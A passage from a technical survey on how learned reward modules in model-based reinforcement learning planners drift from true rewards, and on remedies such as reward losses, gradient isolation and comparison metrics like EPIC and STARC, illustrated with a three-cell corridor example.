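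A reward module that has drifted in other ways can fail when the planner searches deeper. Suppose training with one step of lookahead has produced a reward of 1 for every move right and 0 for every move left. This reward works at depths 1 and 2. At depth 3, moving right from cell 2 earns 1 and ends the episode, while moving left and then right twice earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The planner moves left, returns to cell 2, and makes the same choice again, so it never reaches the goal.

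## How far does a supervised reward loss hold the module to its meaning?

If training on performance alone can move a reward module away from the true reward, the obvious remedy is to add a loss that trains it towards that reward. The usual choice is a regression loss like TreeQN's, which penalises the squared difference between predicted and received rewards. Reinforcement learning agents receive rewards anyway, so adding this loss takes almost no extra work.

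### What the loss settles and what it leaves open

For moves in the data, a regression loss removes most of the ambiguity that behaviour leaves about the reward. Scaled rewards, shaped rewards and rewards that contain future value can all lead to the right actions, but the loss penalises them for differing from the rewards the agent received. In the corridor, the shaped table gives 0 for entering cell 3, where the agent received 1, so its squared error on that move is 1.

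As with MuZero, the loss doesn't directly constrain the output for actions the agent never tried, and planning may favor actions for which the output is wrong. Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, fit a reward model to a fixed dataset by squared error, then query it for whatever states and actions the planner produces. Their agent also adjusts its policy before each move by following the gradient of the predicted return. That gradient depends on the slope of the reward model, but the loss only compares the model's outputs with observed rewards. The method still beat strong baselines on simulated control tasks, perhaps partly because it starts from a policy trained to stay close to the data.

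Another gap is that a reward head that is accurate on real states can be wrong on imagined latent states. In the analysis in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), the reward model's own errors add up linearly with the planning horizon, while the effect of transition errors can grow quadratically.

Designers can narrow this gap by training the module on predicted states too, as TreeQN and MuZero do. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) adds such a loss to a Dreamer-style agent and uses it to update only the reward head. The drawback is that the head can improve its predictions by compensating for the transition model's errors. Suppose the corridor agent moves right twice from cell 1, but its transition model wrongly predicts that the first move leaves it in cell 1. The loss then trains the head to output 1 for moving right from an imagined cell 1.

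Finally, the data may not contain some rewards at all. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well learned rewards transfer between text-based environments. They used a distance that is 0 when predicted and true rewards are perfectly correlated and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. A model trained on household tasks scored 0.212 on those tasks, but 0.542 on science experiments, 0.596 on stacking blocks and 0.618 on online shopping. A baseline with no training averaged 0.540 across all environments. These models learned to rank situations rather than to match reward values, but a model trained with a regression loss would have the same gaps in its data.

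Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a limit on how much such errors can matter when dynamics are deterministic and sufficiently smooth:

error in predicted return ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn

Here ε_rew is the largest reward error over all states and actions, ε_dyn is the largest transition error, and C grows as the reward changes more sharply between nearby states. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 at every step can change the return by 1. The training loss measures the average error on the data, which can be tiny even when ε_rew is large. The limit held in all 525 numerical tests, but the median return error was about 65 times smaller than the limit.

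### The trade-off in a single decision

In TreeQN, the reward output is also part of the action value, so the main loss and the reward loss can pull the module in different directions even for moves in the data. Suppose the value term in one action value is too high by e and can't change. The reward module can compensate by lowering its output by δ below the true reward. If η is the weight on the reward loss, the total loss is:

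loss = (e − δ)² + ηδ²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to δ is zero, so −2(e − δ) + 2ηδ = 0, which gives:

δ = e/(1 + η)

The action value remains too high by e − δ = ηe/(1 + η).

Suppose the corridor agent's value module outputs 1.2 for cell 1 instead of 0.9. The discounted value of moving left from cell 2 is then 1.08 instead of 0.81, so e = 0.27. The true reward for this move is 0, and moving right is correctly valued at 1.

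| Weight η | Share of e absorbed | Reward output for left | Action value of left | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | −0.27 | 0.81 | Right |
| 1 | Half | −0.135 | 0.945 | Right |
| 9 | A tenth | −0.027 | 1.053 | Left |

With η = 9, the reward module is nearly accurate and the agent moves away from the goal. No finite weight removes the drift completely, and a larger weight leaves more of the value module's error in the decision. This may be one reason an intermediate weight worked best for TreeQN on Seaquest. Farquhar and colleagues had suggested that the best setting might lie between free end-to-end training and a fully grounded model.

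The result changes if the value module can learn too, because the loss is then lowest when both errors are zero for any η above 0. The weight affects only the path training takes to that point. If both outputs learn at the same rate in small steps and the reward starts out correct, the reward error rises to about 27% of the original value error with η = 1, or about 8% with η = 9, and then fades. With η = 0, training stops once the two errors cancel, which leaves the reward module permanently wrong by half the original value error.

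In practice, training may not fully correct the value module's errors. TreeQN's value module is only a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state, and its training targets contain estimates that may be wrong. Any error that remains acts like the fixed e above.

MuZero and Dreamer avoid this trade-off because they train reward and value with separate losses, but their reward heads compete with other outputs over the shared latent state.

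### One reward against thousands of pixels

Dreamer's latent state has to support both reward prediction and image reconstruction. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied the balance between these tasks in DreamerV2. The observation loss sums the errors over every colour channel of every pixel, or 12,288 numbers for a 64×64 image, while the reward is a single number. With equal weights, the reward loss was about a hundredth of the observation loss.

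Ma and colleagues multiplied the reward loss by 1, 10 or 100 on three simulated robot tasks: lifting a lever, pulling a handle and hammering a screw. Adjusting this weight alone made the agents learn much faster. To find out why, they trained agents on a fixed set of recordings of the lever task, then gave the models the first 15 frames of a failed attempt and had them predict the next 35 from the robot's actions. With a weight of 1, the model wrongly associated the arm's movement with the lever's and predicted the wrong rewards. With a weight of 100, it correctly predicted that the lever stayed still.

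In this example, the reward head may have predicted a reasonable reward for a lever that the model had imagined incorrectly. If so, the larger reward weight helped mainly by changing the latent state. In a test on all three tasks, a separate network predicted the positions of the important objects more accurately from the latent states of agents trained with a larger reward weight. But removing the observation loss gave poor and highly variable results, so rewards alone didn't provide enough information to learn from.

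HarmonyDream automatically balances the observation and reward losses. For each loss L, it minimises L/σ + log(1 + σ), where σ is learned. At the best σ, an average observation loss of 100 is scaled to 0.99 and an average reward loss of 1 to 0.62, so neither dominates. The method improved DreamerV2's success rates or returns by 10 to 69 percentage points on visual robot tasks. On an assembly task where DreamerV2 learned nothing useful, HarmonyDream succeeded more than 90% of the time. Gains were small in environments with clean images and prominent objects. The balance therefore matters for performance, but these scores don't measure how accurate the reward head became.

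Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve this problem. DreamerV3 compresses large targets with the symlog function, which turns rewards of 10 and 300 into about 2.4 and 5.7. This prevents very large rewards from dominating the reward loss, but it also reduces the loss when the model fails to predict one. There is also still only one reward for thousands of pixels. Ma and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward loss remained about a hundred times smaller than its observation loss on one set of robot tasks.

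### Rewards that are too rare to predict

A reward head can also miss rewards that are in its training data. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) plotted DreamerV3's predictions against the true rewards and found that the head missed many rare ones, including most of those in Crafter. In a robot task with several stages, the head didn't reliably predict the reward for the second stage, and the agent got stuck after the first.

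Their explanation is that squared error penalizes bad timing. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 4. A head that predicts it at step 5 is wrong at both steps and has a total error of 2, while a head that predicts 0 throughout has an error of 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the timing is uncertain, a head can do better by spreading its prediction out. If the reward is equally likely to arrive at any of three steps, predicting 1/3 at each gives an expected error of 0.67. With absolute error, predicting 0 at all three steps is best, which may be why that loss did especially badly in the robot task.

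Before training, DreamSmooth replaces each reward with a weighted average of the rewards near it in time. Prediction improved for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements tested. However, a prediction counted as correct if it exceeded half of its target, and the Gaussian smoothing used in Crafter reduces an isolated reward of 1 to a peak of about 0.13. The reward head trained on smoothed rewards therefore had a much lower threshold to pass.

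The performance results don't depend on this threshold. Smoothing substantially improved scores on the staged robot task, turning a block in a robot hand, and loading rocks into a truck. Making the reward head larger had almost no effect. Training it more often on sequences with rare rewards helped, but less than smoothing did.

In Crafter, by contrast, agents trained with Gaussian smoothing did worse than ordinary DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspected that the head had learned to predict rewards early, including some that never came. When they tested this by averaging over different periods, using only past rewards worked best, using both past and future rewards was worse, and using only future rewards was worst.

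Smoothing also changes what the head represents. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging over past rewards is a form of potential-based shaping if the state includes the agent's history, so it preserves the optimal policy. Averaging over future rewards makes the target depend on what the agent does next, which makes it more like a value. Either way, the head can fit its labels perfectly without outputting the immediate reward.

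### Labels for situations that never happened

A stronger way to anchor the module is to label situations the agent hasn't experienced. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method called ReQueST, which works as follows:

1. It learns a model of the environment from random behaviour.
2. It uses this model to generate hypothetical sequences. Some maximise disagreement between several reward models, some maximise or minimise the predicted reward, and others are as different as possible from earlier examples.
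3. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. It retrains the reward models on these labels and repeats the process.

Maximising the predicted reward finds the errors a planner would exploit, so the user can correct them before the agent acts.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the need for such labels with a runaway trolley. One user wants to minimise the number of people harmed, while another objects to diverting the trolley towards anyone. The two users agree whenever either track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. To tell their rewards apart, we need a case with more people on the current track and at least one person on the other. Such a case may never occur in ordinary data.

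In a navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and its agent never entered one, while the baselines learned to recognise none and their agents failed 75% of the time. For a planner, this kind of label could fill a gap like the one in Mittal and Lee's training data, which contained no collisions. Shah and colleagues' tasks with known rewards constrained the planner itself instead.

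The labels are only useful if the hypothetical situations make sense. ReQueST balances how informative a sequence is against how likely it is under the learned model, because an unrestricted search can produce states that people can't interpret. *Dream to Remember* (2026) avoids training a reward model inside one robot world model because that model isn't accurate enough for optimising a policy.

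Labels can also be expensive, and cheaper ones may be less accurate. Timor and colleagues show that random label errors that average to zero make a standard policy-gradient method's updates noisier but don't bias them. Systematic errors do bias the updates, and generating more imagined sequences doesn't reduce that bias.

### What happened when researchers checked named modules

The planner experiments above mostly measured performance. The closest direct test of whether supervision keeps modules performing their intended functions comes from neural module networks, which answer questions by running small programs. To check the statement "All the dogs are black", the network should use a find module to locate all the dogs, a filter module to keep the black ones, and a count module to count each group. Designers usually train the modules together, supervising only the final answer.

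Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, compared the modules' outputs with human annotations for 536 examples involving images and 215 questions about text. They supplied the correct programs so mistakes in choosing a program wouldn't affect the results. The image score below ranges from 0 to 1, but the modules could score at most 0.89 because they had to choose from a limited set of boxes.

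| Image network | Correct answers | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Restricted count module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted count module, find and filter pretrained on labels | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with each module seeing only the words relevant to it | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible count module had access to image features, so it could perform find and filter itself. Restricting it made the intended modules do more of that work. The labels for find and filter came from another dataset and were used only in pretraining, but the module score remained higher after training on the main task. The best score was still well below 0.89.

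In the text network, Subramanian and colleagues supervised the modules that find numbers and dates. This lowered the overall module error from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The find module's error also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6, although that module had no labels of its own. In a version trained without program labels, adding a module that could extract the answer directly, much like a bypass path in a planner, raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but increased the module error from 6.9 to 9.5.

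Supervision also helped the text network with new kinds of questions. After training on questions about maximums and "greater than", it scored 78.3 on minimums and "less than" with module supervision and 32.3 without it. The image networks did not benefit in this way, and the one with the least accurate modules tended to generalise best.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues later improved modules without labelling their outputs. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021), they added a loss that makes a module give the same output for related questions. For example, "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the longest field goal?" both require finding all the field goals. The loss reduced module error from 46.3 to 13.0 and raised the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5.

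It worked much less well when the pairs covered too few kinds of question. In a smaller experiment, the score on counting questions rose from 36.2 to only 43.0 with pairs for maximum and counting questions, but to 58.8 when Gupta and colleagues added pairs for minimum questions. Without the minimum-question pairs, find could satisfy the loss by always selecting only the longest field goal. Similarly, a planner's reward module could be consistent across tasks but wrong, unless the tasks differ enough to expose the error.

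The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) notes that these remedies have drawbacks, since restricting modules limits what they can learn and supervising them requires more annotation. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) points out that some modules have no correct output that researchers can extract from the data. Its method first trains modules on correct inputs, then gradually replaces these with the network's own predictions, which resembles training a reward head on predicted latent states.

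Research on networks that combine learned concepts with logical rules has found similar failures. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and Teso, 2023) describes concepts with unintended meanings as optimal solutions to the training objective, so better optimisation alone won't remove them. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), when the rules are also learned, supervising the concepts can make them accurate while the rules remain wrong. A planner could likewise have an accurate reward module and still choose badly because its transitions or values are wrong.

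In some ways, planners should be easier to supervise than module networks, since reinforcement learning data include a reward at every step and planners usually combine rewards with fixed arithmetic. But a planner searches for the actions that score highest, so an error too rare to affect a module network's average performance could determine what a planner does.

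## What does blocking gradients into the reward module achieve?

A reward loss competes with the loss on the agent's final output, and increasing its weight only shifts the balance between them. Gradient isolation prevents one of the losses from changing the module at all. Designers can isolate the module by stopping gradients, freezing weights or training the parts in separate stages. But the module's meaning also depends on the latent states it receives and on how the planner uses its output, and isolation often leaves these free to change.

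### Where designers can cut the gradient

The following outline describes an agent with a shared encoder. The function stop(x) passes x forward unchanged but lets no gradient back through.

```
z           = encoder(observation)
r           = reward_module(z)                  # cut B: reward_module(stop(z))
action      = planner(r, value_module(z), ...)  # cut A: planner(stop(r), ...)
reward_loss = (r - received reward)^2
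task_loss   = error in the action or its value
```

Cut A stops the planner's gradient at the reward output. Cut B stops gradients from passing through the reward module into the encoder. The table shows what each method leaves open when the task loss still trains the rest of the agent.

| Method | Losses that can change the module's weights | Losses that can change its inputs | How the task loss can change its effect on the action |
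|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Task and reward | Task and reward | Through any part |
| Cut A | Reward | Task and reward | Through the encoder, values and transitions |
| Cut B | Task and reward | Task | Through any part |
| Freezing a pretrained module | None | Task and reward | Through any part except the module's weights |
| Alternating updates, with each loss training only its own parts | Reward | Whichever loss trains the encoder | Through its own parts, between reward updates |
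| Separate encoder plus cut A | Reward | Reward, for real observations | Through the values and transitions |

Freezing the reward module keeps its weights constant but doesn't block gradients. Gradients from the task loss can still pass through the module to the encoder, which then learns to produce latent states that give more useful rewards.

Alternating updates isolate the reward module only if the two steps use different losses. Shah and colleagues used the same imitation loss for both steps, so their alternating method didn't isolate the reward tables.

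A separate encoder protects the module's inputs only for situations the agent has observed. Deeper in a plan, the module receives states predicted by the transition model, and the task loss can change those predictions.

None of these methods guarantees that the reward module influences the action. Suppose a one-step planner in the corridor has a reward module that correctly outputs 1 for entering cell 3. If staying away from cell 3 lowers the task loss, the value module can learn to output −1.11 for that cell. The total is then 1 + 0.9 × (−1.11), or about 0, so the reward no longer makes the planner choose that cell.

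### How a frozen module changes its meaning

Suppose the corridor agent represents each cell by two numbers, and its frozen reward module outputs the first number for the cell the agent enters. At first, this output equals the true reward. Further training then changes the encoder, rotating every latent state by 10 degrees around the origin.

| Cell entered | Latent state before | Reward before | Latent state after | Reward after |
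|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.17, 0.98) | 0.17 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.98, −0.17) | 0.98 |

Each push against the wall in cell 1 now earns 0.17, so pushing forever is worth 0.17/(1 − 0.9) = 1.7. Going to the goal from cell 1 is worth only 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88. A planner that looks far enough ahead will stay at the wall, even though the reward module's weights haven't changed.

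The agent's other parts needn't get worse when the encoder changes. If the encoder rotates the latent space and the transition model rotates with it, the transition model predicts the next latent state exactly as well as before, so a loss on its predictions does not reveal the change. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, use this freedom to prove a related result about planners that score states by their distance from a goal in latent space. If a world model predicts perfectly and two goals lie in different directions from the current state, one can change the latent coordinates to make either goal the closer one without making any prediction less accurate.

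Distance in latent space is effectively a fixed reward formula, and experiments show how much its usefulness depends on the encoder. The experiments compared this distance with a critic trained to estimate the number of steps to the goal, in a task where an agent must go through a doorway to reach the next room. On the 100-step version, a standard sampling planner using one world model had a success rate of 13.3% with distance and 73.0% with the critic. Using another world model, its success rate was 52.0% with distance and 49.3% with the critic.

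If the task loss flows through the frozen module into the encoder, its gradients will counteract the 10-degree turn, because an agent that stays at the wall performs badly. But the loss depends only on behaviour, so the encoder could also change until the frozen module outputs shaped rewards, or rewards that compensate for a wrong transition model. In that case, the drift happens in the encoder even though the module's weights are frozen.

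Designers can prevent this by freezing the encoder too (as Dreamer 4 does during practice), giving the reward module its own encoder, or continuing to train the module on the reward loss so that it adapts as its inputs change.

### Separate training and corrections in concept bottleneck models

The best evidence on isolation comes from image classifiers. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a concept predictor and the second stage that turns concepts into an answer:

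- Independent training fits the second stage to the true concepts.
- Sequential training finishes the concept predictor first, then fits the second stage to its predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, with a loss on the concepts and a loss on the answer.

In a planning agent, independent training would mean training the planner on true rewards and connecting the reward module afterwards. Sequential training would mean freezing a finished reward module and training the planner on its outputs.

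Koh and colleagues tested whether people could correct the models by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. On knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten were correct, though it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. A joint model with a very small weight on the concept loss became slightly less accurate when it received the true concepts. Its second stage had learned to use something other than the concepts as people define them.

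The result on bird photographs is more surprising because the joint model predicted concepts slightly better than the separately trained ones (3.1% error compared with 3.4%), yet corrections helped it less. A more accurate module can therefore benefit less from corrections. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers made the corrections, since the second stage took unbounded scores and they had to choose one to stand for "true". When they used probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error in naming the species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

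How well corrections worked depended on more than isolation. When Koh and colleagues replaced the second stage of the X-ray models with a linear one, corrections became less effective even under independent training, and they couldn't explain why. Joint training also did no worse than independent training when they changed the backgrounds behind the birds. Both had an error of 0.482, compared with 0.627 for an ordinary network.

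Independent training has another drawback that sequential training avoids. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* describes it as a mismatch between training and use, because the second stage learns from true concepts but later receives noisy predictions. Similarly, a value module trained with perfect rewards might not cope with the errors of a learned reward module.

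### Why separate training doesn't stop leakage

Leakage is information that a concept output carries beyond the concept itself. Joint training encourages it because extra information about the answer reduces the loss. One might expect leakage to disappear when the concept predictor trains without seeing the answer.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a concept predictor's outputs can carry information beyond its concepts even when no gradients from the downstream task reach it. They used handwritten digits with the fours and fives removed, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They trained the concept predictor first, froze it, and then trained a second network to tell from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The true concepts are useless for this, because the answer to both is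 always no. The second network still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

This happened because the outputs were probabilities, which depend on how close an image lies to the boundary of each concept. Some digits look more like a four than others, and the second network could use those differences. The concept predictor was not trained to supply this information, but nothing had removed it from the outputs.

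A reward is usually a continuous number, so it can carry information in the same way. Suppose a separately trained reward module outputs 0.02 for moving right from cell 1 and 0.01 for moving left, when both should be 0. The reward loss is tiny, and a planner that only adds up discounted rewards can do little with such a difference. But a value iteration network's trainable kernels and final layer could learn to amplify it. A reward map also has a number for every cell, so it can carry far more information than the single output of a reward head.

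Rounding the module's outputs to binary values isolates the module, because a rounded output doesn't respond to small changes and so passes back no useful gradient. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also lists binary concepts, along with separate training, among the proposed remedies for leakage. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even binary outputs can carry more information than people intend. They defined meaningless concepts by randomly dividing the space of digit images, then tried again to predict whether a digit was odd or even. With 100 of these concepts, the second network reached 78.3% from binary labels and 92.4% from continuous predictions.

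Leakage gets worse when the labels omit information the task needs. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the labels covered only two of the numbers. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A network that received the two true labels scored 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model with two outputs scored 0.999, so those outputs must have carried information about the third number. Adding a third, unlabelled output for the missing information didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably represent the third number.

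### Measuring the leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned leakage into a number. Their main score for a concept is:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the predicted one and y is the answer. I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. The score is above 0 if the prediction carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts.

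Ordinary accuracy can miss a serious leak. On one set of synthetic images, two jointly trained models both had perfect concept and answer accuracy, to three decimal places. When Parisini and colleagues gave each model the true concepts, one did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The models differed only in the weight on their concept loss, which was ten times higher in the model that did well.

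Raising this weight further reduced leakage, but never to zero, and training often failed when the weight was too high. Models with binary concepts and independent training had leakage scores close to zero. This is consistent with the experiment with random binary concepts, because the score counts only information beyond what the true labels contain, and those labels happened to be informative about the digits.

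Parisini and colleagues also identify several causes of leakage, including labels that leave out something important and a second stage with the wrong form. The wall penalty in a value iteration network looks like a case of the latter.

### Allowing leakage but training for corrections

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage, because real concept labels are usually incomplete and a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. It proposes letting the extra information through and adding another loss, which measures the error in the answer after all the predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones, so that the second stage has to respond properly to corrections.

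On a bird task with only 22 labelled concepts, the independently trained model named 47.6% of the species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs and the new loss reached 73.3%, with almost the same concept accuracy, and it improved when given the true concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs to its second stage matched those of the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the new loss.

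A planner could use a similar loss. During training, it would sometimes receive the true rewards in place of the predicted ones and would still have to choose good actions. This might keep the reward module influential even in an agent with a bypass path.

The test is easier than the edits people want to make to agents. Correcting a concept to its true value makes it agree with the rest of the image and the 500 additional outputs, whereas giving an agent a new goal makes its rewards conflict with everything its other parts have learned. A planner trained only with true rewards might respond to corrections but not to new goals. Training with many different reward functions would be closer to the edits people want to make.

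### Agents that learn through a fixed reward

Some recent agents freeze the reward by design. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, train a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. Training has three stages:

1. A world model learns to predict future latent states from both successful and failed attempts.
2. The world model learns to separate successes from failures that look almost the same, such as a gripper that closes on an object and one that closes just beside it.
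3. The world model is frozen, and the policy trains on expert actions and on a reward computed through the world model.

The reward is the negative distance between the future that the world model predicts for the policy's actions and the future in a successful demonstration. Training minimises the policy's imitation loss minus 0.1 times this reward. The gradient passes back through the frozen world model to the actions, then into the policy.

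Freezing matters more here than in most planners, because the reward is part of what training maximises. If stage 3 could also change the world model, it could raise the reward by giving every situation the same latent state, which would make all the distances zero. The main description rules this out by keeping the world model's encoder frozen and separate from the policy's, but an appendix describes the encoder as shared with the policy. If training the policy changed a shared encoder, the meaning of the reward could change too, as in the corridor example.

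Liu and colleagues varied how they built the reward and measured success on 12 simulated two-armed tasks, with standard scenes and with randomised ones.

| Reward in stage 3 | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| World model trained to separate randomly paired successes and failures | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| Similarity to the goal | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| Prediction error | 82.5% | 82.8% |
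| Full method | 85.7% | 86.1% |

With random pairs, the policy did worse than with no reward at all. Liu and colleagues explain that randomly paired attempts differ in scene layout and task progress, so the world model learns to separate these incidental differences. Freezing then preserves this mistake. These experiments vary what the designers froze, so they don't show how joint training would have compared.

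Deb and colleagues also freeze a separately trained reward model, along with the transition model and critic, while their agent adjusts its policy before each move. The reward model reads the state directly rather than a learned latent state, so the moving-encoder problem can't arise. Across 15 datasets of simulated walking and running, the average score rose from 93.9 with the original policy to 98.5 with the adjusted one. This comparison shows the benefit of adjusting the policy, not of isolating the reward.

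Sommer and Schilling likewise train a planner through a frozen world model and a frozen critic. The planner learns to improve a sequence of actions using the critic's score and its gradient. It matched or beat the best existing planners in most of their tests while simulating 9 sequences per decision instead of 9,000. But it depends on the scale and structure of a particular latent space, so it needs retraining for every new world model.

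Researchers have compared agents with and without isolation, and the results differ. Less isolation helped Mittal and Lee's planner a lot and Dreamer 4 slightly, but hurt MPAIL2, the robot that learns from demonstrations. All three comparisons measured performance and isolated different parts of the agent.

### The costs of isolation

An isolated reward module can't compensate for weaknesses elsewhere in the agent. If a designer freezes a value iteration network's reward for pushing against a wall at its true value of 0, the network may plan a path through the wall and get stuck. Training could no longer fix this by lowering the reward, so the designer would have to change the transition model, as Ishida and Henriques did.

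This drawback is small if the other parts are good. On the Martian terrain, for example, an exact planner with a separately trained obstacle classifier beat the jointly trained network.

Freezing also makes errors permanent. Suppose the corridor agent's reward module wrongly outputs 0.2 for pushing against the wall. Pushing forever then appears to be worth 2, so the agent stays there. With cut A, the reward loss still trains the module on the actual reward of 0 for each push, so its output falls and the agent eventually leaves. A frozen module never learns from these pushes, so the agent stays. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed fixing an agent's basic costs in this way, which makes it especially important that they are accurate at the start.

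A policy trained against a fixed reward model tends to find that model's errors. In experiments by Deb and colleagues, one small adjustment before each move gave most of the benefit. Larger or more frequent adjustments helped further on a stable walking task, but they could amplify errors in the model and the critic on a hopping task, where a mistake can end the episode.

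## How can a trained reward module be tested?

Neither a reward loss nor gradient isolation guarantees that a reward module keeps representing reward, so anyone who wants to read or edit a module has to test it. Accuracy, influence and editability need separate tests. An accuracy test compares the module's outputs with the true reward, so it needs a simulator, a game score or people who can label situations. Testing influence or editability means changing the module and observing what the agent does.

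### Why raw correlation misleads

Squared error is the simplest measure of accuracy, but it penalises a module for outputting exactly twice the true reward, which usually does no harm. Correlation ignores scale and added constants. It can still rank modules in the wrong order, as these two modules for the three-cell corridor show:

| Move | True reward | Shaped module | Wall-bonus module |
|---|---|---|---|
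| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left from cell 1 (into the wall) | 0 | −0.09 | 0.2 |
| Right from cell 2 (to the goal) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

A planner that looks far enough ahead goes straight to the goal with the shaped module, but it pushes against the wall forever with the wall-bonus module, even though the wall-bonus module has a much higher correlation.

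Another option is to plan with the module and score the resulting behaviour by the true reward, as Shah and colleagues did with an exact planner. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward scores badly if the agent optimises it poorly, and a bad reward can score well in the test environment. For example, a user might prefer A to B and B to C, while the module correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B. The agent behaves correctly by going to A, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst option.

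### EPIC removes shaping before comparing

Gleave and colleagues' alternative is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two reward functions directly. It has two steps:

1. Convert each reward function R into a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions of R: C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The expectation is over states S and S′ and an action A, drawn independently from distributions that the tester chooses.
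2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

The first step works because shaping changes the average reward for leaving a state along with the individual rewards. Raising the potential Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) by the same amount as the average that the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel.

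In the corridor, suppose the modules compute rewards from the cell the agent leaves and the cell it enters, and the true reward for leaving cell 3 is 0. With all cells equally likely, the average true reward for leaving cell 1, 2 or 3 to a random cell is 1/3, 1/3 or 0, and the overall average is 2/9. The standard form for moving right from cell 2 is then:

1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1/3 − 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.47

For the shaped module, the averages are 0.003, −0.097 and 0.57, and the overall average is 0.159:

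0 + 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.097 − 0.9 × 0.159 = 0.47

The other three moves come out at −0.23 with either reward, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0. The wall-bonus module's distance is 0.16.

The EPIC distance between a trained reward module and the true reward can look small even when the module keeps the agent from ever reaching its goal. Gleave and colleagues prove that the true reward an agent can lose is at most proportional to this distance, but the bound includes a factor of 16/(1 − γ), which is 160 at γ = 0.9. The distance therefore has to be very small before the bound rules out a large loss.

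In practice, the distance still separated good rewards from bad ones. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by several methods for a task where a point must travel around a wall to a goal, then trained new agents on those rewards. Two of the rewards came from Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, which trains a policy alongside the reward. The distances below use transitions from random movement.

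| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | True return of a new agent | True return of the policy trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | −5.2 | – |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | – |
| Comparisons between trajectories | 0.069 | −5.6 | – |
| Adversarial, reward from states | 0.572 | −27.3 | −5.4 |
| Adversarial, reward from states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −5.1 |

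The last two rows show that the performance of the agent that learned with a reward is not a reliable test of that reward. Those agents' policies did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but their rewards were nearly useless for training a new agent from scratch. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the movements those policies made, but not for the different movements a new agent tries.

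The standard form of EPIC needs rewards for transitions that never happen, such as leaving cell 3 after the episode has ended. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned module's outputs for these transitions are inaccurate because the transitions lie outside its training data. It proposes a distance that accounts for the environment's transitions.

### STARC uses the environment's transitions

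STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced, also use the transitions. One version works like this:

1. Pick any fixed policy and compute its values V under the reward being tested. Replace the reward for each action with the expected value of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).
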